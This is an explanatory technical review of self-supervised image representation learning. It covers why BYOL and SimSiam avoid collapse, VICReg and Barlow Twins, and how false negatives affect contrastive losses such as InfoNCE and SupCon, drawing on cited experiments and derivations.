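In 2020 Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht found by accident that batch normalisation might take the place of negative pairs. They had built BYOL from code for a contrastive method, and their network learned nothing because it lacked batch normalisation in the projection head and the predictor. They describe their follow-up experiments in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*.

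They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image encoder, for ten epochs on STL-10, a partly labelled image dataset, using batches of 256 images. As a control, they tried layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over a single sample's features and so ignores the rest of the batch.

| Projection head | Predictor | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation | 57.7% |
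| Batch normalisation | None | 55.3% |
| None | Batch normalisation | 48.0% |
| None | None | 28.3% |
| Layer normalisation | Layer normalisation | 29.4% |
| Random network | Random network | 28.8% |

One batch-normalisation layer in either place was enough for the network to learn, while layer normalisation did no better than a random network. The cosines between embeddings confirm that the failed networks had collapsed. Without batch normalisation, the average cosine was 0.9999 for both positive and negative pairs, compared with 0.88 for positive pairs and 0.27 for negative pairs with it. A network with a contrastive loss and no normalisation in its heads reached 44.1%, so batch normalisation was not needed when the loss used explicit negatives.

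Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that batch normalisation is implicit contrastive learning. Subtracting the batch mean removes what the samples have in common and leaves how each differs from the average. They regard this as equivalent to comparing each image with many others. The equivalence is only partial, because comparing samples with the mean doesn't push the closest ones apart more strongly, as InfoNCE does, so batch normalisation still allows two tight clusters on opposite sides of the mean.

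The encoder itself still contained batch normalisation in these runs, and with longer training the network without it in the heads eventually recovered from collapse. Imbue's *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent' (BYOL)"* replaced the remaining batch normalisation layers with group normalisation, which normalises each sample separately. When trained with ordinary gradient descent, this network collapsed almost at once and never recovered. Restoring batch normalisation only in the heads prevented the collapse.

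### The reply from BYOL's developers

Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) repeated the test at larger scale in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, using ImageNet and a 50-layer encoder. They confirmed that BYOL fails without any batch normalisation, with accuracy falling to 0.1%, but they proposed a different reason. Deep networks train badly when their initial weights have the wrong scale, and batch normalisation corrects the scale. Poor initialisation affects BYOL twice, because its target network is initialised the same way and therefore supplies poor targets.

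To separate the two explanations, they ran one batch through the untrained network and recorded the mean and standard deviation at each normalisation layer. They then removed the layers and used the recorded numbers only to set the initial scales and offsets. Without those layers, no sample could influence another's output. BYOL still reached 65.7% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, so it had not collapsed, although the standard version reached 74.3%.

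They closed most of the remaining gap by combining group normalisation with weight standardisation, which gives each unit's incoming weights a mean of zero and a variance of one. Neither operation uses batch statistics. This version reached 73.9% after they retuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the speed of the target network.

Another of their results supports the scaling explanation. SimCLR also fell to 0.1% when they removed all normalisation, even though it uses explicit negatives. With layer normalisation throughout, SimCLR recovered to 68.0%, but BYOL stayed at 0.1%. Normalisation evidently helps training in ways unrelated to contrast, and BYOL is more sensitive to which kind is used.

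The two sets of experiments are compatible. Fetterman and Albrecht showed that batch statistics can prevent collapse in a setup where BYOL otherwise collapses, but Richemond and colleagues showed that BYOL does not require them. The 73.9% result rules out implicit contrast through the batch as the general explanation for BYOL, though batch normalisation may still have a contrastive effect where it is used.

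The optimiser explains part of the disagreement. BYOL used LARS, which sets a separate learning rate for each layer and raises it when the layer's gradient is small compared with its weights. Under collapse, the gradient in the early layers nearly vanishes, so LARS takes very large steps there and can move the network out of the collapsed state. In Imbue's appendix, the network without batch normalisation escaped collapse under LARS at a learning rate of 0.2 but not at 0.1. Weight decay and weight standardisation could also rescue it under ordinary gradient descent, but final accuracy was only 56% and 51%. Batch normalisation was the most reliable safeguard that Fetterman and Albrecht found.

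Bardes and colleagues found something similar for SimSiam on ImageNet. Accuracy after 100 epochs was 67.9% with batch normalisation and 35.1% without it. When they replaced batch normalisation with a penalty on low batch variance, accuracy was 67.3%.

### How the predictor prevents collapse

If batch statistics are optional, the predictor and the stop-gradient must be able to prevent collapse by themselves. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked out how they do this in a simplified model. The encoder and the predictor are each a single matrix, the loss is the squared distance between prediction and target, and the data vary equally in all directions. If the predictor is also symmetric, the directions along which it acts gradually align with those along which the embeddings vary, and each direction then develops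 independently of the others.

Consider one such direction. Let w be the factor by which the encoder multiplies its input, p the factor by which the predictor multiplies the embedding, and σ² the variance that augmentation adds to samples whose own variance is 1. For SimSiam, the encoder's factor changes at the rate

dw/dt = p (1 − (1 + σ²)p) w

The best prediction of one noisy crop from another is a shrunken one, with p = 1/(1 + σ²). As long as p is positive and below this value, the prediction falls short of the target. Since the stop-gradient holds the target fixed, gradient descent closes the gap by enlarging the encoder's output, so w grows. Without the stop-gradient, training can also close the gap by shrinking the target, and the rate becomes

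dw/dt = −((1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)) w

The bracket is positive for every p, so w shrinks to zero and the encoder collapses.

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, subtracts a further ηw from the rate, so w grows only if p(1 − (1 + σ²)p) is greater than η. With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.04, w grows while p is between about 0.04 and 0.76 and shrinks outside that range. A direction that starts with too small a p therefore shrinks towards zero. This fits the sensitivity to initial weights and learning rates in the BYOL experiments. It also fits the dimensional collapse that Tian and colleagues saw when they trained BYOL on STL-10, where the embeddings grew along some directions and shrank towards zero along others.

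The predictor's alignment with the embeddings suggests a link with batch statistics. Its weights come to reflect how the features vary and correlate over many batches, so it can supply information about other samples even when no layer compares the samples within a batch. Tian and colleagues used this by computing a linear predictor directly from the correlations of its inputs. On ImageNet, it beat a linear predictor trained by gradient descent by 5 percentage points. But a predictor that simply minimised the current prediction error reached at most about 41% on STL-10, compared with 74–75% for one trained in the ordinary way, so good prediction alone is evidently not what prevents collapse.

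Later theory connects the predictor more explicitly to repulsion. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) starts from a lower bound on the information shared by the embeddings of two crops. One term in the bound rewards similarity between positive pairs, and another penalises similarity between unrelated samples. SimSiam's loss contains only the first term, and according to the paper, the predictor replaces the second. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues (2022), who argue that the predictor's gradient moves embeddings away from their common centre and reduces the correlations between dimensions.

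Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this reading. SimSiam collapsed when they removed its predictor. When they added the missing repulsion term to the loss, it reached 88.4% accuracy without a predictor, compared with 89.7% for the original. This shows that repulsion can replace the predictor, but not that the predictor works by repulsion. The derivation also relies on a concavity assumption that does not hold for deep networks as a whole.

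### Orthogonal samples in random networks

Separate theoretical work has examined how a stack of batch-normalisation layers affects a batch before any training. In a deep network with random weights and no normalisation, each layer stretches some directions more than others, and over many layers this leaves all samples pointing in nearly the same direction. Batch normalisation counteracts this by giving every coordinate the same scale across the batch.

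Take two samples with coordinates (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are only 11° apart. Their first coordinates are ten times as large as their second ones. Dividing each coordinate by its root-mean-square over the batch gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the samples are now at right angles. (This is the rescaling step alone. Subtracting the mean first would remove the shared first coordinate and leave the samples pointing in opposite directions.)

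Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved that repeated layers have this effect in general. Their network alternates random Gaussian weight matrices with the rescaling step and has no nonlinear functions. If the columns of H are the embeddings of n samples, the orthogonality gap

V(H) = ‖HᵀH/‖H‖² − I/n‖

compares their dot products with those of n perpendicular vectors of equal length. Here I is the identity matrix, and both norms are the square root of the sum of squared entries. After ℓ layers of width d, the expected gap in the next layer is at most

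2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d)

where α is a positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of H in every layer. The first part shrinks exponentially with depth. The second part remains, but falls as the network gets wider.

The bound is loose. The gap is below 1 by definition, and α cannot exceed 1/√n, so the bound is informative only if the width d is greater than 9n³, which is about 295,000 for a batch of 32. In the paper's simulations, the effect appeared in much narrower networks. Two highly correlated samples became nearly orthogonal in a batch-normalised network of width 32, while two perpendicular samples lined up in a network without normalisation.

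Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, proved a stronger result: with random orthogonal weight matrices and a width equal to the batch size, the samples become exactly orthogonal as the depth goes to infinity. Both proofs require linearly independent inputs, meaning that no sample is a weighted sum of the others. Two copies of one image stay identical through every layer. But if the copies differ slightly and the batch becomes linearly independent, enough layers make them nearly orthogonal, as they would two unrelated images, because the random weights don't depend on which differences matter.

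The nonlinear functions in ordinary networks weaken the effect. Nachum and colleagues studied random networks with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. With full batch normalisation, the typical angle between two samples after 30 layers was about 75°, and without the recentring step it was about 60°. With recentring and ReLU but no rescaling, all samples but one gathered in a single cluster, and the last moved far away at a right angle to it.

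Training then changes the random weights, and the loss can reward similarity between samples that the initial network separated. In Fetterman and Albrecht's trained BYOL network, with cosines of 0.88 and 0.27, positive pairs are far from orthogonal. The evidence that well-spread initial representations help training is also mixed. Daneshmand and colleagues found that networks trained faster when the initial representations were orthogonal, with or without batch normalisation. But Nachum and colleagues trained a network without batch normalisation to high accuracy from initial representations that spanned few dimensions, after correcting only the scale of the initial weights. The theorems show that batch normalisation tends to separate samples at the start of training, but they don't establish how much of this tendency survives.

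### Variance and covariance as part of the loss

VICReg and Barlow Twins put batch statistics into the loss itself, where their effect on collapse is easier to trace. In VICReg's loss, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) restates in full, one term pulls positive pairs together and two penalties act on the embeddings of each set of crops. For n embeddings of d dimensions, the penalties are

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))  and  c = (1/d) Σ_{j≠k} Cⱼₖ²

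where zʲ is the list of values of dimension j over the batch, C is the covariance matrix and ε is a small constant. The variance penalty v acts on every dimension whose standard deviation is below 1. The covariance penalty c discourages dimensions from carrying the same information.

The variance of a dimension is also an average over pairs of samples:

Var(zʲ) = (1/n²) Σ_{i<k} (zᵢʲ − zₖʲ)²

Raising the variance therefore raises the sum of squared distances between all pairs of samples in the batch, even though the loss doesn't define any negative pairs. Unlike InfoNCE, the loss stops pushing samples apart once the standard deviation reaches 1. Like batch normalisation, it also permits tight clusters.

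Bardes and colleagues penalise the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance shrinks as the samples come together. The variance gradient is proportional to each sample's distance from the mean. The gradient of the standard deviation is proportional to that distance divided by the standard deviation, so it doesn't shrink in the same way until ε dominates.

On ImageNet after 100 epochs, VICReg collapsed without its variance and decorrelation penalties. It reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance penalty alone, and adding the decorrelation penalty raised this to 68.6%.

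Barlow Twins, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Barlow Twins*, works with correlations between the two sets of crops. Let Rⱼₖ be the correlation over the batch between dimension j for the first crops and dimension k for the second crops. The loss is

L = Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ_{j≠k} Rⱼₖ²

with λ = 0.005. The first sum asks each dimension to agree across the two crops, and the second asks different dimensions to be uncorrelated. The calculation of a correlation already includes subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a network cannot reach a low loss with constant outputs.

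*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out that Barlow Twins uses the diagonal terms to match the crops, while VICReg uses them to prevent collapse. In VICReg, these terms are the variances of each set of crops, and a separate term matches the crops.

Zbontar and colleagues removed parts of their method in turn and measured accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs. The full loss gave 71.4%, and its first sum alone gave 57.3%. Removing batch normalisation from the hidden layers of the head barely changed accuracy (71.2%), but also removing the normalisation inside the loss reduced it to 53.4%. In this method, the batch statistics matter where the loss compares the outputs. With batches of 256, the method lost almost no accuracy, while SimCLR lost about 4 points.

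### Correlated features and similar samples

Penalising correlations between features seems quite different from pushing samples apart, but Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, proved that the two are closely related. Write the embeddings of N samples as the columns of a matrix K with M rows, one for each dimension. The entries of KᵀK are the dot products between samples, and those of KKᵀ are the dot products between dimensions. Let S be the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of KᵀK, which penalises similar samples, and F the same sum for KKᵀ, which penalises correlated features. Then

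F + Σⱼ ‖rowⱼ‖⁴ = S + Σᵢ ‖columnᵢ‖⁴

The proof is short. Each side adds up all the squared entries of its matrix, diagonal included, and the two totals are always equal.

Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, illustrate the identity. Each of the six ordered pairs of samples has a dot product of −1/2, so S = 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. The two dimensions are uncorrelated, so F = 0. Each of the two rows has a squared length of 1.5 and each of the three columns has a squared length of 1, so the identity becomes 0 + 2 × 1.5² = 1.5 + 3 × 1², and both sides equal 4.5.

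If the lengths of all rows and columns are fixed, F and S differ only by a constant, so lowering one lowers the other equally. With samples of length 1 and equally long dimensions, each dimension must have length √(N/M). Methods usually fix the lengths of either the rows or the columns, but not both. SimCLR scales each sample to length 1, while Barlow Twins standardises each dimension over the batch. The penalties are then no longer interchangeable, although Garrido and colleagues bound the difference between them. Covariance penalties subtract the batch mean first, so the identity applies to centred embeddings.

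Another reason SimCLR fits the theorem only loosely is that S penalises squared cosines and is lowest when samples are at right angles, whereas the InfoNCE loss keeps falling as negatives move towards opposite directions. This difference seems to matter little in practice. A version of SimCLR that used absolute cosines reached 68.7% on ImageNet, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary version.

Garrido and colleagues also changed VICReg step by step into a contrastive method. In 100-epoch runs, ordinary VICReg reached 68.1%. Replacing the squares in its covariance penalty with exponentials like those in InfoNCE gave 68.0%, and applying this penalty to samples instead of dimensions gave 67.9%. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% with a larger head and careful tuning. Much of the reported advantage of methods without negative pairs therefore came from better settings. After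 1,000 epochs, VICReg was slightly ahead, at 73.3% against 72.6% for a version of SimCLR.

VICReg's standard setup uses batches of 2,048 images and embeddings of 8,192 dimensions. After centring, a batch spans at most 2,047 directions, so the dimensions cannot all be uncorrelated. If the variance of each dimension is fixed, the covariance penalty is lowest when the batch varies equally along all 2,047 directions. The embeddings then form a regular simplex, which InfoNCE also favours. Every pair of images in this arrangement is equally far apart, so similar images are no closer than unrelated ones.

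This holds for a single batch with fewer images than the embedding has dimensions. A whole dataset usually has many more images, and the penalties can then be low without every pair separating. In two dimensions, for example, a dataset could have a quarter of its images at each corner of a square, with unit variance and zero covariance. The penalties would be equally low whether each corner held one class or a random mixture of classes.

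## Does contrastive repulsion separate samples that mean the same thing?

A false negative is a negative pair whose two samples share the meaning that the representation should capture, such as photographs of two different cats. Contrastive methods treat different images as negatives without checking what they show, so false negatives occur in any dataset with more than one example of each kind of thing. The loss then pushes the representations of the two cat photographs apart. They need not end up far apart, because other parts of training may hold them together. Even if they do, a classifier may still distinguish both from a truck. The evidence differs in strength for three separate claims: that the loss pushes similar samples apart, that they end up farther apart, and that accuracy falls.

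Whether two samples form a false negative depends on what the representation is used for. Images of two different cats are a false negative for a system that sorts animals by species, but not for one that recognises individual pets. Most experiments treat samples as having the same meaning if they share a label in a standard dataset.

### How often false negatives occur

Suppose a batch holds N random images from K equally common classes. Each of the N − 1 images other than the anchor shares its class with probability 1/K, so on average (N − 1)/K of them do.

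| Classes | Images in batch | Same-class images per anchor | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 25.5 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 256 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 | 98% |

In SimCLR every image contributes two crops, which doubles the number of false negatives but leaves their proportion among all negatives at about 1/K.

Unequal class sizes raise the proportion, because two random samples are then more likely to come from the same large class. For example, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SCCL-DT*, studied models that learn by matching chest X-rays to the radiologists' reports, with the unmatched pairs in the batch as negatives. They calculated that in random batches of 256, an X-ray with at least one abnormal finding appears with an average of 2.78 X-rays from other patients who have exactly the same set of findings. But only 66.8% of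 these abnormal X-rays have any such duplicate in their batch. If they were all equally likely to have duplicates, the figure would be about 94%, so the duplicates must be concentrated in the common combinations of findings.

False negatives, which are unmatched pairs that agree in meaning, make up the largest share of unmatched pairs when a dataset has very few classes. In *RzenEmbed*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to retrieve text, images and videos, partly on image classification datasets, one of which has only two categories. With two categories, about half of the unmatched pairs in a balanced batch are false negatives. The team merged all the image classification datasets before drawing batches, which greatly reduced the number of false negatives.

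### The push on a same-class sample

InfoNCE pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to the negative's softmax probability divided by the temperature. For example, an anchor might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its positive, 0.8 with a negative from the same class, and 0 and −0.1 with two unrelated negatives.

| Temperature | Push on same-class negative | Push on unrelated negatives | Same-class share of repulsion |
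|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 0.0009 and 0.0003 | 99.95% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 and 0.14 | 54% |

At the lower temperature, nearly all the repulsion falls on the one sample that should stay close. Real batches contain many more unrelated samples, which reduce that sample's share. With 500 unrelated negatives at cosine 0, the same-class negative would receive 86% of the repulsion at a temperature of 0.1, but only 0.4% at a temperature of 1.

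Concentrating repulsion on close negatives usually helps InfoNCE, but the closest negatives in a batch are also the most likely to be false negatives, samples that mean the same thing as the anchor. The loss can't distinguish these from true negatives, such as a truck that happens to resemble the anchor.

The push can also interfere with the pull on positive pairs. Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, give the example of a crop of a dog's head. The loss pulls it towards a crop of the same dog's fur and pushes it away from similar fur on another dog. This conflict may explain why Wang and Liu found that positive pairs on CIFAR-100 were less similar in networks trained at lower temperatures.

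### Uniformity against tolerance

Spreading samples evenly over the sphere prevents samples of the same class from clustering tightly. For example, a batch might contain 250 images in ten equal classes, with two crops of each image that the encoder maps to the same point. The encoder could place all 250 images equally far apart, or it could merge each class into a single point and place the ten points equally far apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is 0.02 for the first arrangement and 3.89 for the second, although the second would be ideal for a classifier. At a temperature of 1, the losses are 5.21 and 5.28, so separating every image lowers the loss only slightly.

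Wang and Liu call the conflict between spreading embeddings evenly and keeping similar samples close the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. They measured tolerance, the average cosine similarity between samples of the same class, in networks trained at different temperatures. They also tested a variant of InfoNCE that repels each anchor only from its 4,095 closest negatives, taken from stored embeddings of the training set.

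| Loss | Temperature | Tolerance, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Tolerance, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.07 | 0.04 | 79.75% | 0.093 | 71.53% |
| InfoNCE | 0.3 | 0.178 | 83.27% | 0.380 | 75.10% |
| InfoNCE | 0.7 | 0.333 | 82.69% | 0.427 | 69.03% |
| InfoNCE | 1.0 | 0.372 | 82.21% | 0.456 | 63.57% |
| Closest negatives only | 0.7 | 0.030 | 84.19% | 0.121 | 74.70% |

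A lower temperature pushes samples of the same class further apart. As the temperature rises from 0.07 to 0.3, accuracy and tolerance both rise, as expected if repulsion within a class is harmful. Above 0.3, tolerance keeps rising but accuracy falls, which Wang and Liu attribute to embeddings crowding into one region of the sphere.

The bottom row suggests that separating same-class samples isn't always harmful. On CIFAR-10, same-class samples are even less similar than with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.07, yet accuracy is more than four points higher. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so many of the 4,095 closest negatives were probably false negatives. Pushing only on the closest negatives also beat the best InfoNCE result on CIFAR-100, but fell slightly short of it on ImageNet-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. Wang and Liu note that similarity between different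 classes also fell. A classifier depends on the difference between same-class and different-class similarity, and tolerance measures only same-class similarity.

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) supports this reading. Its experiments on STL-10 compared networks trained with extra weight on close negatives, a correction for false negatives, both, or neither. Using both gave the highest accuracy and made pairs from different classes much less similar than the other versions did.

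### Class collision

A theory of the problem came from Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that the data come from hidden classes, and that an anchor x and its positive x⁺ are independent samples from one class. The negative x⁻ comes from a random class, which is the anchor's own with probability q. They call this event a class collision. The average loss then splits into two parts:

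L = q L_same + (1 − q) L_different

For one negative, the part due to collisions is

L_same = E[ ℓ( f(x) · (f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) ) ]

where ℓ(v) = max(0, 1 − v) is the hinge loss, which penalises any anchor whose positive does not beat its negative by at least 1. In a collision, x⁺ and x⁻ are interchangeable, so the average of v is zero. Because ℓ is convex, L_same is then at least ℓ(0) = 1, and it equals 1 if all samples of a class share one embedding. Arora and colleagues prove that the excess over 1 is at most a constant times the intra-class deviation, a measure of how widely each class spreads. With k negatives and a much larger number K of equally common classes, the weight of this deviation in their bound on the classification loss is about k/K.

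Spread within a class can therefore give a good encoder a higher loss than a collapsed one. In an example like one of theirs, an encoder places the two samples of class A at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two samples of class B at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). (Embeddings need not have length one here.) The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but the average loss is 2.25. An encoder that maps everything to the origin has a loss of 1, so if these are the only two options, contrastive training selects the collapsed encoder.

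In this theory, collisions penalise spread within classes, whereas in the batch of 250 images the loss rewarded it. The two cases draw the positive from different places. If any sample of the class can be the positive, the same samples both attract and repel the anchor, so separating them doesn't lower the loss on average. In SimCLR, the positive is always another crop of the same image, so other images of the class only repel the anchor.

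*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) criticises the theory's assumption that positives are independent samples of a labelled class, since two crops of one image are not independent. The assumption is more plausible if the hidden classes are finer than the labels, such as a specific type of car, and collisions would then also be rarer. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) studies encoders that can map samples to any vectors within a length limit. Its results about the best representations hold, with minor adjustments, whether or not negatives can share the class of the positive pair. Same-class negatives may therefore do little harm when positives represent the whole class.

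The growing weight k/K suggests that too many negatives could reduce accuracy. Arora and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class, and found that extra negatives stopped helping beyond a certain number. But the theory gives only an upper bound on the classification loss, so a larger weight does not necessarily reduce accuracy. SimCLR trained well on ImageNet with 16,382 negatives per anchor, about 16 for each class.

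### What happens without the false negatives

The most direct way to test whether same-class negatives do harm is to use labels to remove them and keep the rest of training the same. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of ordinary negatives are same-class, and accuracy rose. They also developed a correction that works without labels. It raised accuracy by 4.26 points on STL-10, which has ten labelled classes, but only from 73.58% to 74.6% on ImageNet-100, where about one negative in a hundred is same-class. We would expect this pattern if same-class negatives cause the harm, although the two experiments also used different contrastive methods.

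Huynh and colleagues found that removing suspected false negatives affects accuracy even on the full ImageNet, where only 0.1% of random negatives are false. With batches of 4,096 images, each anchor has 8,190 negatives, of which about eight share its class. Removing the two most likely false negatives changed accuracy by as much as one point. In their main comparison, SimCLR reached 66.41% accuracy after 100 epochs, and removing eight suspected false negatives per anchor raised this to 67.43%. The method selected suspected false negatives by similarity, and even late in training only about 40% of them belonged to the anchor's class, so some of the gain may come from weakening the repulsion between similar samples in general.

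When Huynh and colleagues used the true labels to identify false negatives, the gain was 8.18 points. But this version apparently also pulled the same-class images towards the anchor, which gives the network new information about which images belong together. The gain therefore overstates the harm done by repulsion.

Recent results from medicine are less consistent. Liu and colleagues excluded X-ray and report pairs from the negatives if either the images or the reports were unusually similar. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. Their final model had an average AUC of 0.850 on five test sets, compared with 0.837 for the best earlier model. It also learned from two separately trained teacher models, so the exclusion may not account for the whole difference. Only 3.96% of the excluded pairs had identical findings, compared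 with 1.83% of all eligible pairs, though other excluded pairs may have shared some findings.

In *SentZero*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) matched X-rays to single sentences from reports. Sentences such as "The lungs are clear" recur across many patients, so false negatives are frequent. But excluding these pairs from the negatives, or relabelling them as positives, could make the model worse. They got better results by leaving the contrastive loss unchanged and adding a separate loss that pulled the most relevant parts of each image towards the shared sentence.

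A third medical study reports a much larger gain, but its method is hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging*, Ketabi, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 341 brain scans with reports and aimed to push pairs apart less when their reports were similar. AUC for classifying brain tumours rose by at least 22.6%. Their loss penalises an unmatched pair when its similarity exceeds a limit of at most 0.5. However, the published formula sets a lower limit for pairs with similar reports, which would push those pairs apart harder. Either the formula contains an error or the gain has another cause.

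Two inputs can also share only part of their meaning. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) consider a bird and a plane against the same blue sky. Attraction between two crops of the bird image strengthens the sky feature, while repulsion between the bird and the plane weakens it, so the feature's gradient fluctuates around zero. They let the network switch off such features and measured how exclusively each dimension responded to one class of ImageNet-100. This score rose from 14.93 with the method they built on to 36.14 with theirs, but linear evaluation accuracy rose only from 69.63% to 70.44%. The conflict seems to affect how the representation stores information more than how much a classifier can extract.

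### Why classes cluster anyway

Networks trained to separate every image from every other still group images by class, closely enough for a linear classifier to tell the classes apart accurately. This is possible partly because a class can spread widely without overlapping its neighbours. Suppose the centres of two classes are 1 apart in a space of 128 dimensions, and the samples of each class lie at a typical distance of 1 from their own centre, spread evenly in all directions. Two samples of the same class are then typically 1.41 apart, not much less than the 1.73 between samples of different classes. But along the line between the centres, each class has a standard deviation of only 1/√128, or about 0.09. The midpoint is more than five standard deviations from either centre, so a linear classifier would make almost no mistakes.

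*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) proves a bound on classification error that depends mainly on how much samples within a class vary along the line between class centres. The overall spread of a class also affects the bound, but it matters less as the number of labelled examples grows. The paper's measurements on contrastive networks agreed with the bound. Repulsion within a class can therefore push samples much farther apart without reducing accuracy, provided it spreads them in directions that don't lead towards other classes.

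Their title refers to a second result. They compare a close relative of InfoNCE with a version that leaves out all same-class negatives. For any anchor, the two losses differ only through the sum over negatives inside the logarithm. Each same-class term in that sum is at most exp(1/τ), and each of the other terms is at least exp(−1/τ). With K equal classes, the gap between the losses is therefore at most

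log(1 + exp(2/τ)/(K − 1))

Luthra and colleagues limit how far the self-supervised loss can be from one that uses labels to exclude false negatives, which are samples of the same class treated as negatives. At a temperature of 1, the gap is at most 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. With many classes, false negatives therefore contribute so little that the two losses are nearly equal. At a temperature of 0.1, however, the limit for 1,000 classes is 13.1, which is too loose to be informative.

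The bound also holds for any division of the dataset into K equal groups, including a random one. It therefore explains why repulsion need not prevent clusters, but not why the clusters match classes such as cats and trucks. Same-class negatives can still have an effect when the gap is small. On mini-ImageNet, another 100-class subset, training without them gave visibly tighter and better separated clusters.

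In a follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) tested whether the two losses also produce similar networks. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on the same batches and crops, one with same-class negatives and one without. The weights ended up far apart, but the similarities between samples stayed alike in the two networks. They matched more closely with more classes and higher temperatures. The theoretical guarantee contains the same factor exp(2/τ), so it too is weak at low temperatures. The results agree with the removal experiments, where the benefit was larger with ten classes than with a hundred.

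The data and the network must determine which clusters form. Wang and Liu attribute these clusters to heavy augmentation and the ability of convolutional networks to abstract away detail.

Augmentation can link images of the same class through crops that look alike. Suppose one crop of cat A and one crop of cat B both show only grey fur. The encoder can hardly distinguish these crops, so it gives them nearly the same embedding. The loss also pulls each fur crop towards other crops of the same cat, such as its face or tail, so the embeddings of the two cats end up close together. Repulsion could break this link only if the encoder learned to distinguish the two patches of fur. Images of a cat and a truck have few such similar crops, but images of a bird and a plane may both produce crops of sky.

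The links need not be this direct if the network has limited capacity. Parulekar and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Luthra and colleagues, proved that InfoNCE preserves clusters if any encoder that splits a cluster must also separate some image from its own crops. Splitting the cluster would then worsen alignment, so keeping it whole gives the lower loss.

The network's shared weights have a similar effect, because a change that moves one cat's embedding also moves the other's. This is easy to calculate for a linear encoder z = Wx and two inputs of equal length. A gradient step of size η that lowers the dot product of their embeddings multiplies the difference between the embeddings by

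1 + η ‖x₁ − x₂‖²/2

Similar inputs therefore separate slowly, even under the same push. For inputs of length one, a pair with a squared distance of 0.1 separates at a twentieth of the rate of a pair at right angles, whose squared distance is 2. Deep nonlinear networks also tend to give similar inputs similar outputs. This helps keep false negatives together when the network processes them similarly, such as two images of tabby cats in the same pose. The effect is weaker for a close-up of a cat's face and a distant silhouette of a cat, because the images have little in common besides their label.

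## What does supervised contrastive learning show about samples of one class?

Supervised contrastive learning uses class labels in the loss. Its best-known form is SupCon, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. SupCon treats every other crop in the batch that shares the anchor's label as a positive. If the anchor shows a cat, SupCon pulls it toward a photograph of a different cat, which SimCLR would push away as a negative.

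Call the other crops with the anchor's label its partners. Let P be the set of partners, |P| their number, A the set of all crops in the batch except the anchor, and sₐ the cosine similarity between the anchor and crop a. The loss for the anchor is

ℓ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(sₚ/τ) / Σ_{a∈A} exp(sₐ/τ) ]

Each term is an InfoNCE loss with a different partner as the positive, and the anchor's loss is the average of these terms. If no other image in the batch shares the label, the only partner is the second crop of the same image, and the loss reduces to SimCLR's. In a batch of 6,144 ImageNet images, an anchor has about 13 partners on average. The rest of the procedure follows SimCLR.

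### The comparison with cross-entropy

Khosla and colleagues compared SupCon with SimCLR and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy raises the predicted probability of each image's correct label and does not compare pairs of images. The accuracies below are for 50-layer networks.

| Training loss | Uses labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
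| SimCLR | No | 93.6% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 95.0% | 75.3% | 78.2% |
| SupCon | Yes | 96.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% |

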